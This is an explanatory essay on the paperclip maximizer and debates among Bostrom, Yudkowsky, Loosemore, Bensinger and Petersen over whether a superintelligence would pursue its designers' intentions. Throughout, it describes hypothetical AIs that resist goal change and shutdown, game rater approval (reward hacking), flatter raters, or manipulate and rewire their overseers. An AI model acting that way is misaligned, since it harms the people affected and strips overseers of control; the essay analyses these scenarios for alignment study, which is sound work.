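# From "It Would Know What We Meant" to "Nobody Would Build It": How Critiques of the Paperclip Maximizer Changed

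## The paperclip maximizer and the terms of the dispute

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine does not hate people, but it destroys them because their bodies and farmland contain matter that could become paperclips, and because they might try to switch it off. Writers who worry about advanced AI use the example to argue that great intelligence does not by itself bring decent aims.

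People have objected to the example for well over a decade, and the objections have changed. Around 2013 the main one, which the AI researcher Richard Loosemore had made in an essay, was that such an intelligent machine would work out what its designers had meant. By 2018, when the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed the subject in a book, the popular objections were that nobody would build such a machine and that a machine behaving this way would be stupid. Whether any of these objections succeeds depends a good deal on where the machine's goals come from, which differs between versions of the thought experiment.

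### The example as Bostrom published it

The earliest full statement is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short conference paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from creative work in science to good judgment and social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. A corporation does not qualify either, because it is too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. Since the definition includes social skills, a machine that was hopeless at understanding people would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

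Paperclips come up twice in the paper, first in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, and that its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. It would also resist any attempt to change that goal. In the later passage, the machine has this goal because well-meaning programmers made "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paper doesn't describe a factory owner or anyone else asking for paperclips, and the only factories in it are those the machine builds.

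Bostrom also explained why the machine would not change its goal. An agent whose top goal is X judges every option by how much X it will bring about, including the option of changing that goal. Wanting Y instead would lead to less X, so the agent has no reason to change. Bostrom restricted this argument to machines with a definite top goal stated explicitly in their design. Humans, by contrast, have competing drives that shift with their state of mind, and may have no top goal at all. He still recommended building superintelligence with an explicit top goal, because a friendly goal would then be just as stable as a goal of making paperclips. The disaster in the 2003 scenario therefore results from the content of a goal that someone explicitly gave the machine.

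### Yudkowsky's account of its point

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the example a different origin and lesson. He does so in a podcast transcript, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). When Harris wondered whether the example was Bostrom's, Yudkowsky replied, "As far as I know, it's me," but said it could still be Bostrom. He recalled answering somebody who thought humans should not stand in the way of smarter minds, since whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky worried that such a mind would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip.

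Yudkowsky told Harris that the story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe was a distortion that crept in as people passed the example on. He said the first machine with general intelligence would come out of a laboratory that set out to make one, and the researchers there "are not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips, make money, or end all war. He worried about the technical difficulty of getting a machine to have a particular goal, keep it, and carry it out in the real world. Paperclips stand for whatever the machine pursues when that effort fails, on the assumption that the result would be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies.

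Contributors to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, have since renamed their reference page on the subject to fit this account. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* replaces the paperclips with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, and includes a historical note that describes the mix-up in terms now standard in the field. Many readers thought the example described a failure of "outer alignment", in which people give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has said he meant a failure of "inner alignment", in which people give it one goal but its internal processes produce another.

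The record supports Yudkowsky's claim to the word better than his claim about the lesson. On March 11, 2003, he mentioned a machine intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips in a post to the Extropians mailing list. Bostrom presented the paper more than four months later, though he may well have written it before Yudkowsky's post. The post contains nothing about how the machine got its goal. Searches of the old archives have found no earlier message, so the evidence for the original lesson is Yudkowsky's later recollection. An older edition of the same wiki, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, credited the idea to Bostrom.

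Three versions of the story are in circulation, which matters much more here than who came first. In Bostrom's, programmers botch the design of a goal system. In Yudkowsky's, the machine ends up with a goal that nobody intended. In the popular version, someone simply tells the machine to make paperclips. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, starts from the popular version in his blog post *Let's make paperclips!*, which asks readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. An objection that refutes the popular version may not apply to the other two.

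### Goals, utility functions and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on Bostrom's later book, describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, the ends to which it tailors everything else it does. For the paperclip maximizer, steel, electricity, scientific knowledge and its own survival are all instrumental, and it would give up any of them if doing so produced more paperclips.

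A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. An agent built around one works out, for each action open to it, which outcomes might follow and how probable each is, and then takes the action with the highest average score:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximize } \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the number the utility function assigns to that outcome. In a reference entry on the paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky (2015) made $U$ proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Suppose all paperclips last equally long and a failed plan yields none. A plan with a 90 percent chance of yielding a thousand paperclips scores 900. A plan with a 10 percent chance of yielding a million scores 100,000, so the agent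 picks the second plan. If that plan also kills everyone, its score is still 100,000, because human lives do not appear in the sum.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that such an agent could be as intelligent as you like. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, meaning that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, since his thesis requires only that the man could still be excellent at getting what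 he wants.

Yudkowsky's illustration in the MIRI transcript starts with people instead of machines. He imagines a rich visitor from another dimension who offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would get very good at making paperclips, and we would also go on growing food, doing research and defending ourselves, since all of that would help us keep making them. The orthogonality thesis is that a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective as a civilization that wanted the payment.

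Defenders of the thesis acknowledge its limits. Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong conceded that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong therefore defended the narrower claim that, apart from such cases, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal. Yudkowsky added that making a human being smarter may well change that person's values, and claimed only that minds exist for which this is not so. Bostrom noted that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build, whether the goal is arbitrary or respectful of human beings. The thesis is therefore a claim about which minds could exist, not about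 how likely people are to make them.

### Installed and learned goals

The word "goal" covers two rather different things in this debate, and a pair of examples brings out the difference. Take first a planning program that contains this line:

`utility = count_paperclips(world)`

The program ranks its plans by the number that this line returns. This is an *installed goal*, meaning that a person wrote it into the code, where anyone with access can read it or replace it with, say, a count of staples. Armstrong observed that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for machines of this design, since one can swap in any utility function. Early writers on AI risk often had something like this in mind. Humans would write a fairly weak program, a *seed AI*, which would then improve its own code until it was superintelligent, while keeping its original goal.

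Installed goals go wrong when the code captures less than its author wanted. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes likely whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user specifies that she should get as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which fully meets the specification. Armstrong mentioned the same hazard as a familiar one in programming, where designers may put in exactly the goal they chose and realize only afterwards that they wanted something else.

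A neural network that answers questions consists of a great many adjustable numbers, and at first its answers are gibberish or close to it. Human raters score the answers, and after each round a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After enough rounds, the raters are pleased with the answers. The programmers wrote the training procedure, which produced the network's habits, but the network contains no line reading `utility = rater_approval`. Whatever the network now tends to bring about is a *learned goal*.

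Armstrong offered an informal test based only on behavior. By this test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. When raters score a network's answers during training, several tendencies would survive equally well. Raters will favor a network that gives true answers, but much of the time they will also favor one that gives confident answers or agrees with what they already believe. If the raters cannot tell these tendencies apart, their scores will not distinguish them. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

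Bostrom's 2003 example is about an installed goal with a mistake in it. Yudkowsky's is closer to a goal that a network learns in training, although his phrase "randomly rolled utility function" uses the vocabulary of goals written in code. This mixed vocabulary is one reason the two sides have so often talked past each other.

### Three questions that run together

The other reason is that an argument about the paperclip maximizer can be about whether the machine would understand what its designers meant, whether it would act on that understanding, or whether anyone would build it and give it power.

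A superintelligence would, more or less by definition, understand what people meant. A machine that surpasses people in social skills could work out that a stationery firm wanted a few million paperclips and a habitable planet. Yudkowsky insists that he never thought otherwise. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay about the burning building, because people were citing it as proof that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called that reading false. The essay was about how much a superintelligence would have to *want* before a wish became safe.

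A machine can understand what its designers want without being motivated to do it. The program with the counting line could use a perfect model of its designers' wishes to predict when they will reach for the off switch, but those wishes would affect its choice of plan only insofar as they affected the number of paperclips. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that we might enlist the superintelligence itself to determine the real intention behind a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. But this helps only if the machine already aims to do what people really intend, and somebody has to give it that aim first. Bostrom immediately warned that the option of deferring to the machine was no excuse for carelessness about its top goal. In the trained network, understanding and motive are harder to distinguish from the outside, because a good model of the raters improves the score whether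 the network uses it to help them or to flatter them.

Whether anyone would build a paperclip maximizer depends on what the term means. If it means a machine whose owner tells it to make paperclips and imposes no other limit, Yudkowsky agrees with the skeptics that nobody would, as his remark about researchers who "are not dumb enough" shows. If it means a machine that came out of training with an aim its makers did not choose, they could build one without intending to, by building something powerful and being wrong about what it would pursue.

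### Main texts, 2012 to 2019

- May 2012: Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will*
- November 2012: Richard Loosemore, *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*
- May 2013: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Five Theses, Two Lemmas, and a Couple of Strategic Implications*
- September 2013: Rob Bensinger, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*
- 2013: Armstrong, *General Purpose Intelligence*
- 2014: Richard Loosemore, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*
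- July 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- February 2018: Steven Pinker, *Enlightenment Now*
- February 2018: Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the conversation that MIRI transcribed
- June 2019: Evan Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization*
- October 2019: Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible*

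## The original objection: a superintelligence would see that its plan contradicts its goal

In November 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in *Moral Machines*, on the *New Yorker*'s website, that an all-powerful computer told to maximize human pleasure might "consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". He compared such machines to a genie that gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Loosemore replied the same month in *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

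He replied that a machine unable to tell the difference between maximizing pleasure and drugging everybody would be hopeless at many other things too. It might not know that a million amps would fry its own circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. He wrote that a machine this confused "would never have become powerful in the first place".

### The contradiction argument

Loosemore's target was an imaginary machine that other people had defined as brilliant enough to outwit humanity, yet unable to see that a plan everyone on Earth rejects would not make them happy. When Rob Bensinger, a contributor to LessWrong, criticized the essay in September 2013, Loosemore protested that Bensinger was criticizing the wrong argument. He "did not advocate the (very different) line of argument" that a machine too dumb to understand an instruction to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous.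 A quick reader could still take the essay to be saying that stupid machines are harmless, because one sentence comes close to it: "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat."

In the argument he disowned, the machine fails to understand an instruction. In his own, the machine already has the goal, believes it is pursuing it, and picks an action that defeats it. The steps are roughly these:

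1. Designers give a superintelligent machine the goal "make humans happy", and the machine sincerely pursues it.
2. Its reasoning leads to a plan such as the dopamine drip, and every person on the planet objects that this would not make them happy.
3. The plan contradicts the goal, because making people happy implies that they get some say in the matter. A huge part of human literature is about how people are unsure what happiness is, change their minds about it, or don't want too much of it.
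4. The machine goes ahead anyway, so it has failed to see the contradiction.
5. To defeat humanity, the machine would have to grasp many other things just as subtle, including how people will try to unplug it.
6. Nobody has given a reason to expect a mind that fails so badly over happiness to succeed brilliantly at everything else. Until somebody does, we should not regard such a machine as a threat.

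A lot depends on the word "sincerely" in step 1. Loosemore said the word came from Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, who had told a radio audience that a superintelligence might be programmed to make humans happy and then sincerely think it was doing so by putting them on a drip. In the 2013 debate, one of Loosemore's opponents rejected this premise. He argued that the designers intended the machine to have one goal, X, but it had always had a different goal, Z, which matched X in everything they had seen so far. The drip is a crazy way to pursue X, but it may be an excellent way to pursue Z. Loosemore answered that insincere machines were "a story for another day". His opponent thought the hard part was getting a machine to have goal X at all, and that Loosemore had assumed this was already solved.

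The contradiction in step 3 also requires that the machine's goal be happiness in the ordinary sense of the word. Marcus had written about pleasure, and by 2013 Loosemore was writing about happiness. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) considers what would follow if designers defined pleasure by its neurobiology. On one account, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation. A machine maximizing that gloss could use drugs or surgery to apply as much of it as possible to every sensation, or rebuild people's brains so that they got the most gloss from lying motionless on the ground. Neither plan contradicts the neurobiological definition of pleasure.

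Loosemore's argument is pretty good against a machine whose goal really is benevolence, and some of his opponents had invited it by describing their scenarios carelessly. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014) quotes a MIRI question-and-answer page by Muehlhauser about a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" that nonetheless rewires people to be happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore found it odd to call such a machine superintelligent, since most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the same thing. It is at least as odd to call the machine benevolent, and a reader who rejected Loosemore's argument also thought that Muehlhauser should have written "apparently benevolent motivations". With that correction, the machine was never benevolent, so the contradiction argument doesn't apply to it.

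### Checking with people

Loosemore also addressed goals that are coded incorrectly. He thought any sensible version of the code would tell the machine to compare the results of its plans with the verbal description of its goal. If the two didn't match, the machine would treat the code as defective and shut down for repairs. One opponent called this a fail-safe and predicted that a clever machine would find a way around it. Loosemore replied that the check was part of the goal rather than a fail-safe, so the machine would be as motivated to carry it out as to do anything else.

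Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2011. He called it "an extremely good idea" but pointed out that a machine that prefers whatever makes its programmers most satisfied with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer 2015 version of his paper, accused Yudkowsky of quietly assuming that efficiency outranks every other directive. Loosemore said that designers could rank efficiency lower, and the scenario would then not arise.

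The two men were describing different programs. Yudkowsky's maximizes the programmers' satisfaction, which brain surgery increases, while Loosemore's has a rule against acting without permission, which covers brain surgery. Loosemore's is the better design, and warnings about genies don't refute it. But it needs some definitions. Talking to the programmers is also an action, and a persuasive machine could talk them into nearly anything. A commenter in the 2013 debate asked what counts as a mismatch. If any inconsistency stops the machine, it will stop whenever it tries something new, but with a looser standard it will sometimes do things that people would have hated. Deciding which inconsistencies matter takes human judgment, which the programmers would have to build into the check.

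A machine that follows the rule does so because somebody succeeded in building it that way. To show that the frightening scenarios were incoherent, Loosemore needed intelligence alone to make a machine follow the rule. He instead proposed a way to avoid those scenarios, which is useful but doesn't show that a machine will be harmless if its designers leave the rule out or get it wrong.

### Whether the incoherence would spread

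Steps 5 and 6 depend less on what the goal means, because they are about the machine's history. Loosemore argued that a machine that ignores an inconvenient truth about the dopamine drip has probably "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", in which case it would never have become superintelligent. In later comments he granted that certain kinds of planning software would behave as crazily as his opponents feared. But he said engineers already know how erratic such software is, so nobody will ever get a dangerous intelligence out of it.

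This is a prediction about engineering, and it could be true even if nothing in the scenario is contradictory. But a machine with a bad goal may behave well while it is weak. One commenter imagined a robot whose task is to fetch a banana from behind some guards as quickly as possible. If it has only a little money, it offers to buy the banana. If it has a teleporter, it goes straight to the banana, and if it has a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. Someone who had only seen the robot offer money might think the armed one had gone mad, but it has the same goal and is still using the fastest method available.

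A pleasure-maximizing machine could have a similar childhood. As long as it can't rewire anybody's brain, its best plan may be to recommend good music, which will delight its makers. It will also be learning about the world. It has a reason to correct mistakes about electric current, because they would damage it whatever its goal was. But giving people pleasure they don't want isn't a mistake by the standard of its goal. Loosemore's childhood argument therefore works against machines that reason badly about everything, but is much weaker against machines that reason well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

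### The programming dilemma

Bensinger's essay also quoted a different argument, which a LessWrong commenter called Jiro had posted beneath Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building. Suppose somebody tells a machine to make paperclips and it kills people. If it didn't know that the person meant "make paperclips without killing anyone", it wasn't a superintelligence. If it did know, the programmers could have prevented the disaster by programming it to "make paperclips in the way that I mean". Jiro credited the point about ignorance to another commenter, MugaSofer, and added that one can always ask the machine how it intends to fulfill a wish, and make the wish only if the answer is satisfactory.

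Loosemore thought that a machine with the goal of making people happy could not be both so clever and so wrong. Answering him requires describing a dangerous machine that isn't incoherent. Jiro's argument allows for a machine that understands people perfectly and still doesn't do what they want, but it offers a remedy, so a reply has to show that the remedy is hard to apply.

Bensinger opened his essay with a parody that combined two arguments. If a machine doesn't understand "Be Friendly", it is too dumb to harm us, and if it does understand, designing it to obey is "childishly easy". Loosemore said he had never made the first argument, and the second is Jiro's. Loosemore had some reason to be annoyed, though his own sentence about dumb AIs had made his argument easy to misread.

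Jiro's remedy, "make paperclips in the way that I mean", is an English phrase and not a program. A commenter pointed out that a programmer could write a procedure called `doWhatYouMean()`, but the machine would execute whatever the procedure contained, which might not be what anyone meant. Giving the machine the instruction in English doesn't help unless somebody has already built it to act on what people say. A superintelligence's knowledge of what we mean is part of its model of the world. To use that knowledge as a goal, the programmers would have to specify which part of the model the machine should act on, and they might have to do so before it had learned enough to have such a model.

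A commenter called Kawoomba suggested a delay to avoid this problem. For a set number of years, the machine's only goal would be to build accurate models of everything it encountered without affecting any of it. Then it would ask for a new goal, and its owner would tell it to adopt whichever one the owner would most want it to have. By then it would understand that instruction. Critics objected to the phrase "without affecting" because everything a machine does affects something, so the programmers would have to say which effects count. A machine that took the phrase too seriously might destroy itself, or kill everyone at once to prevent bigger disturbances later. Kawoomba replied that the machine could simply read data, and that "no large effects" would still be easier to define than friendliness. That may well be true, but it is much weaker than Jiro's claim that the fix was easy.

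Jiro's remedy looks less far-fetched today than it did in 2013. Developers have since trained language models partly on the models' own judgments of whether an answer fits a written set of principles, so using a machine's grasp of ethics to change its behavior is now an ordinary engineering technique. But developers who train a model this way still don't write the resulting goal into it, and they have to find out from its behavior whether the training worked.

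### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

In a 2014 paper presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Loosemore tried to identify the mistake behind all the scenarios he disliked, which he called the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*. A machine built on this doctrine cannot consider that its own reasoning might be wrong, even when it meets strong evidence against its conclusion. It may hold the conclusion with only some degree of probability, but once it has settled on a plan, nothing it learns from the surrounding context can make it reconsider.

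Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know its conclusions could be wrong. It would know that many of its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, so it couldn't be sure of recognizing a true instance of, say, an infelicity. It would also know that new information could overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that engineers may still be revising its reasoning methods. Because its time and memory are limited, it would have to cut its searches short, and its conclusion might depend on where it stopped. In Loosemore's summary, the machine would have to hold both "I know I am fallible" and "I must behave as if I am infallible".

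He thought that a machine in this position would notice the flaw in its design and switch to one that took in as much context as possible (he called such designs "swarm relaxation"). It would put the checking code in the most secure place it could find. He concluded that even the worst-designed machine of this sort would end up safe.

Loosemore cited the *Golem Genie*, a creature that Muehlhauser and Helm had invented, as proof that people really believed in the doctrine. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years, when humanity must give it a complete and consistent set of moral principles. It will then enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time. If no set is ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone mentions to it. The name comes from the golems of Jewish folklore, which in some stories do exactly as they are told.

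Two of the genie's properties cause trouble. "Superpower" means it can reshape reality, and will do so by methods people don't expect. "Literalness" means it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", even when the results violate common sense. If humanity tells it that pleasure is the only good, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasurable experience forever. If told to minimize suffering, it would kill everyone painlessly.

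Loosemore misread the literalness of Muehlhauser and Helm's genie as "a clear statement of the Doctrine of Infallibility". Literalness concerns what the genie will accept as a statement of values, and it is compatible with constant doubt about matters of fact. A literal-minded genie could still doubt whether it had correctly identified the smallest possible mind. Muehlhauser and Helm were using the genie to test moral theories, and they wanted it to carry out each theory exactly so that readers could see whether they liked the result.

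Loosemore had better reason to suspect that the example relied on an assumption with little argument behind it. Muehlhauser and Helm said that a real superintelligence would resemble the genie, because common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind need not have. In a footnote, they said they meant a machine whose goals take the form of a utility function over states of the world. They preferred to call it a "machine superoptimizer", since the word "intelligence" makes people think of modesty and honesty. The genie is literal because Muehlhauser and Helm assumed that somebody would install its goal by writing its values down in exact terms, and that it would then pursue whatever had been written.

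### From doubting a belief to doubting a goal

The infallibility argument infers that a machine that knows its reasoning can go wrong will doubt a plan that its makers call a mistake. This doesn't follow for a machine with an installed utility function. All the facts on Loosemore's list can affect $P(o \mid a)$, the machine's estimate of what will happen, but $U(o)$, the value it gives each outcome, stays as the programmers wrote it.

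Suppose a drip scores 100 units of pleasure per person if it works and 0 if it fails. The machine is 99 percent confident that the drip will work, so the plan has an expected score of 99. Its programmers then show it that its models of drugs are often wrong, and it lowers its confidence to 80 percent, which reduces the expected score to 80. If the best alternative is good food and music for everyone, which is certain to score 10, the machine will still choose the drip. The programmers now object that this isn't what they meant by pleasure. The machine can believe them completely and still choose the drip, because its calculation doesn't include what they meant.

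Several people made this point to Loosemore. One wrote that the machine would update its conclusions on the evidence, but that those conclusions would have little to do with what it cared about. Another thought the doctrine should be about infallible *goals*, and gave two examples. If a machine's goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a certain sample, arguments about true happiness are irrelevant to it. If its goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, they can convince it that it misheard them, but not that it should listen to the rest of humanity instead.

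A reader of Loosemore's 2015 version asked him to imagine that an AI's programmers had defined benevolence by a rule called B001 but would, on reflection, have preferred B002. The reader granted that the machine might well realize this, but asked why a machine programmed to maximize B001 would switch to B002. Loosemore replied that he had been using "benevolence" in its normal sense, that his essay was about the gap between that sense and the code, and that the reader was reciting the standard line the essay had demolished. This doesn't answer the question, because the essay explains why the machine would notice the gap but not why it would follow the programmers' intentions over their code.

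In the discussion that followed, Loosemore described the doctrine in a second way. In this version, the machine understands that its programming is lousy and that the results will be catastrophic, but its wiring compels it to go ahead. A commenter objected that doing something dumb because you think it is right differs from knowing it is dumb and being unable to stop. Loosemore saw no substantial difference, and said that the compelled machine was close to what he had meant in both cases. But the difference determines whether the machine contradicts itself. It does if it knows it makes errors but can't admit to one. If it only knows where its goal came from and pursues it anyway, it is much like a person who knows that the craving for sugar evolved when food was scarcer and still wants cake.

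Loosemore also reported that Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose warnings about power-seeking machines the paper attacks, had agreed at the symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. It isn't clear which version of the doctrine Omohundro meant. If he meant the one in which the machine is compelled to act as it does, he conceded nothing to Loosemore's argument.

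Other readers accused Loosemore of winning by definition, as though he had said that no *true* superintelligence would put anyone on a drip. He answered with an analogy. If someone claims that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, you can reply that sea slugs have soft mouths and are far too small without redefining "sea slug." That is a reasonable defense of his method, since he was arguing from how the machine would have to work, not from a definition of intelligence. But his argument depends on the infallibility doctrine, and the people who described these machines didn't need that doctrine.

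They did need the machine's goal to be separate from its beliefs, so that evidence wouldn't change it. A utility function written in code works like that, but it isn't obvious that every mind has to. One commenter, who didn't much like Loosemore's paper, complained that MIRI kept treating a feature of one design as a law for all designs.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen made a stronger argument against this separation between goals and beliefs. He argued that a superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal was, and would probably become ethical in doing so. He took most of his premises from Bostrom's book.

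He began with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. It is unclear whether the term covers staples, clips 20 nanometers long that could never hold paper, clips so flimsy that they snap when used, or clips in a computer simulation. It is also unclear whether a normal clip still counts once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used the clip, into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximizer is much less threatening. Programmers could settle a few of these questions in advance but not all, so the machine would have to learn the rest of its goal.

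This leads to a puzzle that Petersen called Hume's dilemma. To learn a goal, rather than change it at random, the machine needs some standard for judging one version better than another. But then that standard looks like its real final goal, which it hasn't learned. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. Scrooge comes to value company over cash, and we think he has improved. Petersen proposed *coherence* as the standard. The machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, all of which is also open to revision. He argued that coherence is definite enough to guide this search but too formal to be a goal itself.

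One of Bostrom's own proposals, which Petersen took to be a kind of coherence reasoning, shows how doubt could extend to goals. The machine considers many possible utility functions $U_i$ and weights each by the probability that it is the right one, given the world in question. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \sum_{i} P(U_i \text{ is right} \mid o)\, U_i(o)$$

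The programmers' protest could matter a great deal to this machine, since it might be evidence about which $U_i$ is right. But somebody has to supply the criterion for "right", and the machine will follow that criterion as faithfully as a simpler machine follows its utility function. Petersen admitted that it was a mystery how to specify this criterion, and quoted Bostrom's remark that the method was "wildly computationally intractable".

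To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen returned to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street had imagined a similar woman, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concluded that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

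The boundaries of a self, he continued, are vague for software. A program can copy itself, merge its memories with another's, or hand a task to a successor. A shared purpose connects all of these, and Bostrom had called such a connection a "teleological thread". Petersen followed the thread backwards. The machine will see that its human designers directed it toward their goals, just as it directs its successors toward its own. It will ask why they wanted paperclips, and settle on making useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist, the machine will see that she too had predecessors, and that there is no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. Petersen thought that making all of those goals cohere is more or less reasoning ethically.

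This is a much better argument than the one from infallibility, because it explains how the designers' intentions could become part of what the machine cares about. The step back from the machine to its designers is still hard to accept. A machine may learn exactly what its makers wanted, treat it as merely a fact about its origins, and still be coherent. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and many of them use contraception without feeling any conflict. If shared goals are what hold a thread together, a machine that has already settled on a different goal isn't part of its designers' thread. Petersen's answer to this applies only to a machine that is still working out what it wants. He also cited the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and pursues it consistently.

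Petersen also meant something specific by learning. His machine reasons about what its goal should be, and treats the goal as unsettled while it does so. A network that picks up a goal in training may never reason this way.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. Unlike Loosemore, he also allowed for an exception. Engineers might be able to specify a prototype clip exactly, including its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and the goal of maximizing the number of those clips might be enough to get a superintelligence going. Petersen wrote that "we would still be in serious trouble" then, because such a machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal and no reason to consult anyone's intentions.

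## The reply that the machine would understand its designers and not care

Bensinger's September 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, is about a machine that knows exactly what people intend but has no reason to consult those intentions. In its opening parody, someone asks a superintelligent genie to fulfill their values, ends up in a heap of ashes, and reasons that this can't have happened. A superintelligent genie couldn't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and it couldn't have hated the wisher, because nobody built it to. Bensinger replies that the wisher has overlooked a genie that understands the wish but is indifferent to what the wisher meant. Such a genie would respond to the words in whatever way best suited the values it already had.

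### Yudkowsky's two earlier essays

Bensinger presented his essay as a sequel to several older ones, two of which contain most of the idea. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from 2007, describes the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until an acceptable outcome occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user enters a rule that makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's center. The device blows her out of the building. It has no mind, so a misunderstanding can't explain the result.

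Yudkowsky then let the user try to repair the wish. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The user could also rule out crumbling walls, or a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire, but there would always be more to rule out. A human rescuer doesn't need such a list because blowing up the building would never occur to them. The wish would also have to specify what could be sacrificed to save the mother. Most people would let the family dog die to save her, but they might hesitate over a convicted murderer, or over every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish "smaller than an entire human morality" is safe.

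The device has an emergency button for users who regret their wish, and it treats any future in which someone presses the button as extremely bad. It can avoid a press either by satisfying the user or by stopping the user from reaching the button, as happens in the story when a flaming beam falls on the user. The button therefore doesn't reliably get the user's real wishes into the machine, although it looks like a way to do so.

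Yudkowsky sorted genies into those you can safely tell to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. A safe genie shares all your standards, so you hardly need to make the wish. These categories exclude a powerful genie that shares enough of your standards to handle an ordinary request and asks about the rest. Loosemore wanted to build roughly that kind of genie.

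The other essay, *Ghosts in the Machine*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2008, is about why people expect a program to do more than its code says. It borrows stories from people who had tutored beginning programmers. Computers ignore the comments in a program, but several students used them to make polite requests because they didn't see how else the computer would know what they wanted. One student typed in a cookie recipe line by line. Another wrote a program that printed its totals before calculating them, so they always came out as zero. He thought the right order was obvious and that the computer should have worked it out.

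Yudkowsky thought people were wrong to imagine a little ghost inside an advanced AI that reads its instructions and decides how to follow them. He wrote that there is no ghost: "The program is the AI." Deep Blue played better chess than its programmers, but all its good moves came from code they had written. They could not have built a very fast processor and typed in a request for good moves.

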